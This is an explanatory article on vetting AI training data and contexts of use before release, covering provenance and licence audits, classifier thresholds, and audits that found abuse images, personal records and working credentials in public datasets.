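# Vetting AI training data and intended contexts of use before release

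## What vetting before release covers

Vetting an AI tool before release means checking its training data and its context of use against stated criteria while somebody can still change, delay or stop the release. The training data is the text, images or records from which the developer built the tool. The context of use covers the task, the users, the place, the inputs the tool will receive and what people do with its answers. A hospital about to buy a program that reads chest X-rays could ask whose X-rays the developer trained it on and what right the developer had to use them. It could also ask whether the program will work on scans from the hospital's own machines and whether a doctor will look at the scans again afterwards. The developer can best answer questions about the data, but the hospital, as deployer (the body that puts a tool to use), often knows more about the setting.

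Calls for such checks predate the chatbots that now dominate the subject. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published ten recommendations on AI in public life, four of which concern vetting. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) asked companies to run "rigorous pre-release trials" so that faults in training data or design would not amplify bias and error. They wanted standards for tracking the provenance of training data (where it came from, who made it, how it changed and on what terms others may use it) throughout its life. They also wanted companies to keep monitoring systems after release, across different contexts and communities, and called for standards for auditing systems "in the wild".

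Campolo and colleagues gave reasons for vetting both data and context. Developers tend to use whatever data is easy to get, they argued, citing an OpenAI experiment that trained a model on a year of messages from Reddit, whose users are a skewed sample even of people online. For context, they pointed to mapping apps that send some drivers on longer routes to spread traffic, but cannot tell when one of those drivers is heading to a hospital in an emergency. The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a commentary published the day the report was released, compared the trials the institute wanted with those for a new drug, and argued that the companies that profit from a system should lead the testing.

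### How a large model is made

Most of the tools that worried the institute in 2017 did one job, such as scoring defendants or sorting patients. A large language model can do many, and its developer makes it in stages, each with its own data. Few companies disclose the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of making a model with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

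Pretraining comes first and takes most of the effort. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large corpus. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, very short pages and non-English text cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added scientific PDFs, computer code and other sources, and drew a final mix of 3.87 billion documents, or 5.9 trillion tokens, from the whole pool. A person reading one document a minute without stopping would need more than 7,000 years to read that mix.

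Large models can train on tens of trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion, and its *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a corpus of 25 trillion for a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models.

Later stages use far less data, and people choose it more carefully. After pretraining, the Olmo team ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and worked questions. Then came fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good answers. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of answers to train the model toward the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Because the model itself produces the text at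 this stage, a vetter has to check the tasks and the scoring rule.

Much of this later data is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. More than half of the Olmo team's midtraining mix is text the team labels synthetic. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA collected about 3.7 million answers to mathematics problems from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. Synthetic data makes vetting harder because a fault in the first model's training data can reach the new model through the first model's answers, and the new model's developer may be unable to inspect that training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives the base model of DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 4 out of 24.

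### When a check can still change the outcome

Checking takes the least effort before any data is collected. The Olmo team's crawler for scientific PDFs followed each site's instructions for bots and did not bypass paywalls, so it never collected restricted documents.

Between collection and training, a team can still drop or rewrite documents with modest effort. Ettinger and colleagues did so for personal information in the PDFs, using a criterion clear enough for an outsider to apply, which was whether that type of document is intended for the public. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but the team kept documents such as the paper and removed those such as the statement. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained at that point. Developers can also test a corpus on small models before committing to it. To choose the proportions of its mix,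 the Olmo team trained many models of only 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each and compared the results. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, suggests testing harmful content in a similar way, by training versions with more and less of it and seeing which gives the safest outputs.

Even during pretraining, changing the data affects the model, and the timing matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only harmless text until the researchers introduced safety material, such as examples of refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. They introduced it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Under ordinary text generation, the base models that met the material after 20% or 60% were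 the safest, and those that never met it were the least safe. With a generation method that steers away from text the model itself marks as unsafe, introducing the material at the start worked best. These are small models, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones, but the results are still evidence against checking data only once, at the start.

Faults in training data become much more expensive to correct after pretraining. Olmo 3's larger model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million. About 47 of those days were spent on pretraining, midtraining and a stage for long documents. A fault in the fine-tuning set takes days to repair, but properly removing one from the corpus means repeating most of the run. A cheaper alternative is "unlearning", further training meant to remove something the model has picked up. According to *Understanding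 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, unlearning may suppress the behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in place. Once the model is finished, the developer's remaining options mostly concern how it is used: forbid some uses, require a human check, or hold the release.

### Classifiers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers first screen them with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each document is to belong to some category. The classifier is usually a small model trained on labelled examples. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every document that scores above it.

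Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 that are hazardous. The developer tries a loose threshold and a strict one.

| Threshold | Documents flagged | Hazardous ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 270 | 90 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. The loose threshold misses 10 hazardous documents and removes 180 harmless ones, while the strict threshold misses 40 hazardous documents and removes 20 harmless ones. Which is better depends on what the developer is filtering. A developer may willingly lose some useful chemistry documents to remove instructions for a weapon, but probably wouldn't accept a similar loss of harmless documents to remove rude language.

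Both kinds of error grow with the size of the dataset. Filtering a web pool of 9.7 billion documents at the loose threshold, with the same proportions, would leave in 9.7 million hazardous documents and remove about 175 million harmless ones. Precision also falls when hazardous documents are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents were hazardous and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 33% to just under 5%, because the true finds would fall tenfold while the false alarms would barely change.

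Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged documents, but to estimate recall they have to look for misses among the unflagged ones. At the loose threshold, that means reading nearly a thousand documents to expect a single miss. A check can also easily pass over the difficult cases, as happened with NVIDIA's safety data. The team translated its examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped any whose similarity to the original fell below 0.8, which removed 10 to 15% of each language. Staff then checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand, but these are the easy cases, because a threshold makes most of its mistakes on items that score close to it.

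### What vetting is not

Vetting is different from documentation, though people often confuse them. Documentation records what went into a model and what it is for, as in datasheets for datasets and model cards for models. A developer can document a bad corpus faithfully and release the model anyway, or check a corpus and publish almost nothing. DeepSeek's disclosure scores in *What Carries Forward?* fall from 6 out of 24 for its first language model to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the team filtered machine-generated and templated pages out of its web data. A low disclosure score is evidence about what outsiders can know, but it gives little evidence of how carefully the developer checked.

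After a check, a vetter may filter the data, which means removing the flagged items. Much ordinary filtering has a different purpose, which is to get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Most of the web pages that the Olmo team discarded were spam, duplicates or in the wrong language. Filtering for quality can even work against safety. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters made the resulting model produce more toxic text. Checks can also lead to the removal of data with unobjectionable content. NVIDIA kept about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 recorded research sessions by an AI agent in a public dataset, because the sources of the rest lacked clearance for commercial use.

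Testing the finished model examines its outputs and can reveal a fault without revealing the cause. It overlaps with vetting when the test reproduces the intended setting, which a general exam does not. Monitoring begins after release and covers real use, so any harm it detects has already affected someone. The AI Now Institute asked for monitoring as well as trials, arguing that testing "in a lab" may miss errors and blind spots.

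### Two thought experiments

Even a thorough check of the data does not replace a check of the context in which a system will be used. Suppose a company trains a dosing assistant on millions of prescriptions. Every record is accurate, every patient consented, and the hospitals signed proper licences, but all the patients were adults. If a clinic installs the assistant on a children's ward, the lack of data on children is a gap. In an adult clinic, the same data would be complete, and an inspector could not tell from the prescriptions alone where the assistant would be used.

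Researchers in the United States compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and one method learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives the doctors' explanation that asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, reach a hospital sooner and get aggressive treatment, often in intensive care. The pattern was real. Caruana (2022), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the problem, says such a model is good for health insurers, who want to know who will actually die, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. If a hospital used it for admissions, it could send home patients whom intensive care had been saving. After vetting, the team withheld its most accurate model because they judged it too risky for real patients, and used a simpler one.

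A tool can also be acceptable in use but have a problem in its training data. For example, a forum's moderators might use a tool that scores each incoming message for abuse, which its developer trained on years of racist threats and thousands of private diaries copied without permission. The tool works well, outputs only a score and leaks nothing, so its use would pass inspection. The diarists still have a complaint, and had one before the tool first ran. The threats are different, because a program that recognises abuse needs examples of it. To an inspector who didn't know the tool's purpose, the diaries and the threats would look equally bad.

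Including some toxic text in a language model's training data can make its toxicity easier to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of one billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. On a standard set of test prompts, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100, the clean model scored 41.4 and the model with 10% 4chan scored 49.5. The researchers then applied light "steering", which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The clean model's score fell to 36.3 and the other's to 16.3. Preference tuning also left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, but by a smaller margin. Above roughly 10% 4chan, the benefit under steering began to shrink. The researchers propose that a model with plenty of toxic examples forms a more distinct internal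 representation of toxicity, which later training can more easily suppress. They used less than half a percent as many tokens as Olmo 3, so their results don't establish 10% as the right proportion for other models.

### The case for vetting

The argument for checking both data and context before release rests on four premises.

1. Faults in training data are either wrongs in themselves or change what the model does.
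2. A checker can find those faults in a corpus of billions of documents.
3. Somebody can describe the setting of use in advance.
4. Tests before release can forecast how the tool will perform in that setting.

Premises 1 and 2 carry the case for checking data, and 3 and 4 the case for checking context. They can fail separately.

The diaries show why the first premise needs the word "either". The other half of that premise, that data changes behaviour, has good support, though the change is often in an unexpected direction. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's conduct more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. The premise therefore supports looking at the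 data, but it gives much weaker support to the common assumption that anything that looks bad should be removed.

The second premise is strongest when the fault lies in a single document, as with a bank statement, because a classifier scores documents one at a time. Some faults can't be traced to a single document. A corpus can under-represent a group even if every page in it is unobjectionable, and BlueDot raises the possibility that a model could work out how to make a bioweapon from harmless-looking scientific papers, even after the developer has removed all explicit instructions.

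The third premise is harder to satisfy for general-purpose models, because developers sell them for uses that customers have yet to invent. The AI Now Institute anticipated this problem in 2017 and suggested that developers license such models for "approved uses" whose risks someone has considered. Developers would then not have to foresee every setting, as long as they could restrict the models to those they had examined. Their ability to do so depends on contracts and enforcement, and restricting use means giving up sales.

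The comparison with drugs seems to support the fourth premise most strongly, but the pneumonia model shows how that premise can fail. In the usual test, testers would set aside the records of some of the hospital's past patients and have the model predict which of them died. The model would have passed even with its asthma rule, because doctors had rushed the asthmatics in that group to intensive care too. The error would have appeared only when admissions staff began to act on the predictions and asthmatics stopped getting the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

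## Where the data came from and on what terms

A vetter can check a corpus's provenance, meaning its origins and terms of use, before reading any of it. Provenance is separate from quality. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, contained the kind of long, edited prose that developers want, but the rights holders had never agreed to its distribution. Millions of patents are in the public domain, but *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) warns that their wording and repetition differ substantially from ordinary language, so a model trained mainly on patents would probably write badly.

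Provenance also covers more than lineage, which is the record of which sources data passed through and how it changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that for a model trained on a web crawl, the list of web addresses matters less than whether the developer obtained the pages lawfully and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. A developer could have a complete list of addresses and not know either.

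### What a provenance record holds

A good record has an entry for each source in the corpus. The entry names the source, who collected the data, how and when they collected it, and the licence with any restrictions. It also lists each processing step, such as removing duplicates, and gives the version number of the dataset used for training. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) adds whether the data is real or synthetic and, if synthetic, the prompt that produced it.

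Each entry needs a date because terms change. The licence for full-text versions of a Finnish news agency's archive ended in February 2025, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), so an undated entry for that archive couldn't show whether a developer had permission when it obtained the text. Consent also needs its own line, separate from the licence, because someone who published recipes under an open licence in 2009 allowed any reuse but probably never considered that language models might be trained on them.

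Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format, datasheets for datasets, in 2018. The makers of a dataset write down why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. This works for one dataset, but a developer who combines hundreds would have to read hundreds of datasheets. With machine-readable formats such as Croissant, which the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face uses, a program can read the documentation instead. Croissant standardises the fields, but *SetGo* (2026) points out that the format does not detect missing information.

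A datasheet also describes a dataset at one moment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) instead proposed a running log, to which staff can add entries but whose old entries they cannot change without detection. The log records technical events and decisions, including who approved a data source, who waived a rule for it, and why. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an entry, an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find a mismatch. A developer who controls the whole log could still hide an edit by recomputing the hashes from that entry onward, so stronger versions register hashes with an outside timestamping service.

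The chain protects an entry from later changes, but it doesn't show that the entry was true when it was written. For example, Books3 circulated online under the MIT licence, a very permissive licence that the uploader had no right to grant, and an audit trail would have preserved that false label.

### An audit of 1,858 datasets

The largest early test of such labels came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 44 popular fine-tuning collections to the 1,858 datasets inside them. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported online, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. They classified the licences by permitted use and, where a dataset had several, applied the strictest. They then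 compared their results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

The summary reports that the sites omitted over 70% of licences and got over 50% wrong. The underlying counts show that all three sites omitted licences about equally often, but the accuracy of the labels they did provide varied a lot.

| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Listed licences in a different use category from the auditors' |
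|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 14% |

The errors could matter commercially. Of the 432 datasets the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The auditors recovered many of the missing licences but found none for 31% of the datasets.

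### How records get lost

Most of these datasets reach developers inside a larger collection, and information can be lost each time the data is repackaged. The new collection's makers cite the previous collection instead of the original sources, and may attach their own licence. That licence can be valid but cover very little. For example, several large web corpora carry the ODC-By licence, which applies to the compilation, while the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it.

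Licence terms continue to disappear after training. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. One popular model carries the permissive Apache-2.0 licence and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence, and three have "share-alike" terms, which require anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms. Across the whole sample, 62.3% of chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for share-alike terms.

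A lost label does not prove a breach. Share-alike terms bind only adaptations, and Mahari and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. The sample also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and the rest could lose labels more or less often. Still, the figures show that a vetter who reads only the model's licence learns very little about the data.

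One remedy is to make the provenance record harder to separate from the data. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) describes storing each image's provenance inside the image file. Plain text has no equally convenient place for this record, and a developer's cleaning steps would probably remove it anyway.

### What the courts have made of it

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, a US federal court held in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Fair use is an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that liability depended on provenance. On the court's reasoning, two companies could train identical models on identical books and face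 very different claims if one bought its copies and the other downloaded them from a pirate site. A vetter could not tell which company was which by inspecting the text or the finished model.

The law on training AI with copyrighted work remains unsettled. In 2025 one US court accepted Meta's fair-use defence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and another rejected Ross Intelligence's in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the two rulings as evidence that fair use depends on the case, and argues that a developer is safer with permission it can prove. Few developers can prove permission from the files they download. Permissive licences usually require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets in the paper's audit lacked it.

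### Building a whole model from known sources

Two projects have each applied a different provenance rule to an entire pretraining corpus. The Common Pile includes only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Apertus, a family of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, uses openly available web pages unless the site's owner has opted out.

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and code. They rejected some collections that others had used, such as YouTube Commons, because they could not be confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence. For web text, they used a program to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Many of the pages it found were not fully open. For example, the notice on one page applied only to a photograph above a copyrighted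 article. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where all the content was openly licensed.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the result. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat older models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, possibly because personal blogs and pages about hobbies or sport rarely have open licences.

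The main drawback was the limited amount of data. For a second model trained on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a similarly sized model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Other licensed corpora are smaller still. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* of van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) has about 520 billion tokens, of which 36 billion are Dutch text found in no other pretraining corpus.

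Site owners use a file called robots.txt to state what crawlers may collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when the crawler visited. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025)RETROACTIVELY applied the January 2025 versions for the million largest English-language domains and the million largest other domains. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens, which still left 15 trillion tokens for training.

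A controlled experiment by an overlapping group suggests that this filtering has little effect on general ability. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with and without pages from sites that had opted out. Over ten standard tests, the filtered model averaged 42.8 and the unfiltered one 42.5. Removing 1,158 news sites as well left the average at 42.6. Filtering made more difference in medicine. When the researchers further trained a filtered model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens, adding back the blocked medical publishers raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0. These results don't show whether the gap grows in larger models.

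Licence rules had a more visible effect on fine-tuning, where data is scarcer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller model on a public mixture called Tulu 3, with and without the datasets that had unsuitable licences. Without those datasets, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 0.538 to 0.391 under one scoring method and from 0.513 to 0.253 under a stricter one. The average of the other eleven scores barely changed. A developer bound by licences would therefore want to know which abilities the model had learned from the excluded datasets, and look for a licensed substitute. That may be difficult, because in the audit by Mahari and colleagues, datasets closed to commercial use covered twice as many kinds of task, on average, as those open to it.

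Even Apertus does not have a complete chain of provenance. Its preference tuning used answers written by Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not released their training data. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

### Tracing sources instead of documents

The Common Pile and Apertus projects both made most of their decisions about whole sources and didn't try to establish the owner and terms of several billion documents one by one. The Common Pile has a manageable 30 sources, and its team checked a thousand websites by hand within one of them. The Apertus team needed a program to read up to two million small files, which is trivial compared with training a model. Scale is therefore a poor excuse for having no records at all, especially for fine-tuning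 data, where volunteers traced 1,858 datasets.

Source-level records miss some material, mainly because sources copy text from one another. Fan and colleagues searched their corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with New York Times pages. Filtering out the sites that had opted out reduced the share of these documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles republished elsewhere. Openly licensed sources can have the same problem on a smaller scale, as when a public-domain government report quotes a book still in copyright.

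Another weakness of the opt-out rule is that it counts silence as permission. The Apertus team kept a site's pages when they could not retrieve its robots.txt file. Also, whoever runs the site controls the file, and they may not have written any of the site's content. A novelist whose book appears on a pirate site cannot edit that site's robots.txt, and the site's operators have little reason to block crawlers for the novelist.

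## Unlawful and private material in training data

Some material should be kept out of a training corpus regardless of what a model would learn from it. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example, because possessing them is illegal in most countries. Private records such as passport scans and medical files should also be excluded, as should working passwords and keys (strings of characters that let programs log in to services). Anyone who downloads the dataset can read the passport or use the key without running a model.

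An item belongs here if the objection to it would remain even after the developer deleted the finished model and kept only the data. The victims in the abuse images, the owners of the keys, and the diarists whose diaries went into the forum's abuse filter would still have their complaints. Objections to toxic posts or weapon instructions mostly concern what a model might do after training, and finding such text takes classifiers that judge its meaning.

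Removing abuse images is therefore worthwhile even though it may not make the model safer on its own. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology, suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from a team that filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

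The boundary is least certain for personal information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) compares privacy laws and finds that EU law protects information about any identifiable person, even if it came from a public web page, while California law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. In one of the paper's examples, with details changed to protect the person, a high-school student had given a news site a photo taken at a queer event. A vetter who checked just whether the page was public would keep the photo, even though the student had agreed only to its use in a news article.

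### How the detection tools work

The main way to detect abuse images is to compare hashes. Child-protection organisations keep hash lists of images their staff have confirmed as abuse. A checker computes the hash of each image in the corpus and looks it up in the list, so nobody has to view the image.

An exact hash changes if anyone alters the file at all, so a cropped or resized copy no longer matches. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes the image's visual pattern, so similar images get similar hashes. The checker decides how close two hashes must be to count as a match, trading precision against recall, as with a classifier's threshold. Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has reported. Finding those images requires a classifier, and a person with legal authority must then confirm what it flags.

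Pattern matching can find identifiers that have a regular format, such as US social security numbers, which are usually written as three digits, two digits and four digits with hyphens between them. Names have no fixed format, so tools like Microsoft's Presidio add a trained model that picks them out of sentences. If the text is inside an image, another program has to read it first. Hong and colleagues found that Presidio mistook random strings of digits for account numbers. It can also miss numbers in unusual formats, and it would probably find nothing in "the baker on our street is back from rehab", although the neighbours would know who that was.

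Many services issue access keys in a recognisable format, so a scanner can find them by pattern. It can then test each key with the service, which rules out expired keys and made-up examples. This makes precision very high, but the scanner still misses ordinary passwords, which have no set format, and keys to services it doesn't cover. A count of working keys also leaves out any that their owners have cancelled since the dataset was released.

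### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION had filtered the list before release, using keywords and its own classifier. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) tested how well that filtering had worked (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

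In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described how he looked for child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset. He began with the images LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA so that Stanford never downloaded the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones and checked those with PhotoDNA too. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one segment led to 2,773 search results. A classifier from Thorn was used to look for previously unknown abuse images, and a list of exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children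 (NCMEC) turned up more known ones.

The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier might hold more. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) reports that it matched the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, plus a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates, but it covers only unaltered files of images already on those lists. Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes matched 1,714 links. The Canadian centre's list of 14 million hashes, the longest available, matched 1,129, so exact matching against that list alone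 would have missed about half of the links LAION removed.

As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million links whose images had both suspicious keywords and a score above 0.95 on its classifier for unsafe content. Most of the abuse images Thiel found scored above that threshold, but he supplied hashes for 92 that scored below it. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that anyone building a web dataset get hash lists from expert organisations.

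NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, stayed online for longer. It had been available since June 2019 when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined it in 2025. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive or harmful images of minors. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The image count is also incomplete, because the centre did not look for images it hadn't seen before.

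### Personal records in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, holds 12.8 billion image links with captions. Its curators blurred faces by default and warned in its datasheet that it very likely contained sensitive data. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it (12.8 million samples). They used Presidio and keyword searches to flag captions and text inside images, then inspected the flagged items by hand.

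The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates. To count résumés, they searched the text inside images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images they could download. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé that wasn't an obvious fake. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, which left 168 résumés. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of people who can be found online. Some résumés listed a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

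These figures are low estimates because the keyword search missed some résumés, the last step excluded real applicants with no public profile, and the text searches focused on English.

The audit of the face blurring is the most useful part for a vetter because it tested a safeguard that the curators had already applied. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. Manual checks confirmed real human faces in 854 of those images. Most of the faces were tiny, but some were clear. This implies that the whole dataset contains at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. The curators had measured their detector's recall at about 91%, against 94% for Rekognition, so they knew it would miss some faces.

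### Working keys on Hugging Face

In 2026 Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face for leaked credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The company makes TruffleHog, a tool for finding such credentials, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

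The credentials varied greatly in importance. Many of the database logins were for tutorials and hobby projects, and the median database on MongoDB, a popular database system, held only 2.8 megabytes. But the largest held 618 gigabytes, and 223 of the tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, allowed full write access to their owners' projects. An attacker could use such a token to insert malicious code into software that other people install. One credential gave access to personal data on 3.7% of the world's population, by Ayrey's estimate.

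The team tested the credentials, which makes the total hard to dismiss as a vendor's exaggeration but required logging in to other people's accounts. The team checked only details such as the size of a database and did not read the contents. It shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing.

### Why outsiders found the faults

In all of these audits, outsiders found the faults after release, mostly with tools that had existed for years. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed all the known abuse images while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Instead it used keywords such as "underaged", a legal term that people who post abuse images are unlikely to use.

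Ignorance of the risk only partly explains why datasets are released with unlawful or private material in them. CommonPool's curators warned of the risk themselves, and 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats that abuse images might get into their datasets. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) argues that companies find it cheaper to deal with such material after someone else has identified it. The curators ran checks, but neither group delayed release because of the remaining risk.

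The pattern may also reflect which failures become public. Outsiders can only audit datasets they can download, and a developer who removes abuse images from a private corpus may never mention it. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) reports that in 2025 it flagged 1,098,047 items in public web data as possible abuse material and removed them before training its models. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, or 0.4%.

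That precision is acceptable for removal, since a web-scale corpus can lose a million harmless images with little effect. But Amazon also sent all the flagged items to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC said that none of the 2025 reports from Amazon's AI division were actionable. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reports did not even include the flagged files. Amazon would have done better to keep its loose threshold for deletion but have a person check each item before reporting it, as the Senate Judiciary Committee says it now does.

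Other large companies also scanned their training data and together made only "a handful of reports", according to MediaPost. They may have used stricter thresholds, had cleaner data, or missed more.

### Why withdrawing a dataset is difficult

By the time of the CommonPool audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. A publisher can take down its own copy and ask others to delete theirs, as LAION did, but can do little to make them comply. Models already trained on the data also remain in circulation after it is withdrawn. Thiel estimated that thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 existed in late 2023, and he knew of none that had been removed because of his findings.

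When a dataset consists of links, deleting an image from a website stops later users from downloading it, but earlier users still have it. About 21% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample failed in 2025, although all had worked two years before. The captions for those links, including any names, remained in the dataset. Copies on other websites can also outlast the original. The researchers traced one document with a social security number to an account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had taken it from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

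Removing links to abuse images from a published dataset can expose those links. Dataset repositories record every change, so if LAION had removed only the abuse links from LAION-5B, anyone could have found them by comparing the two versions. LAION avoided this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links led to abuse.

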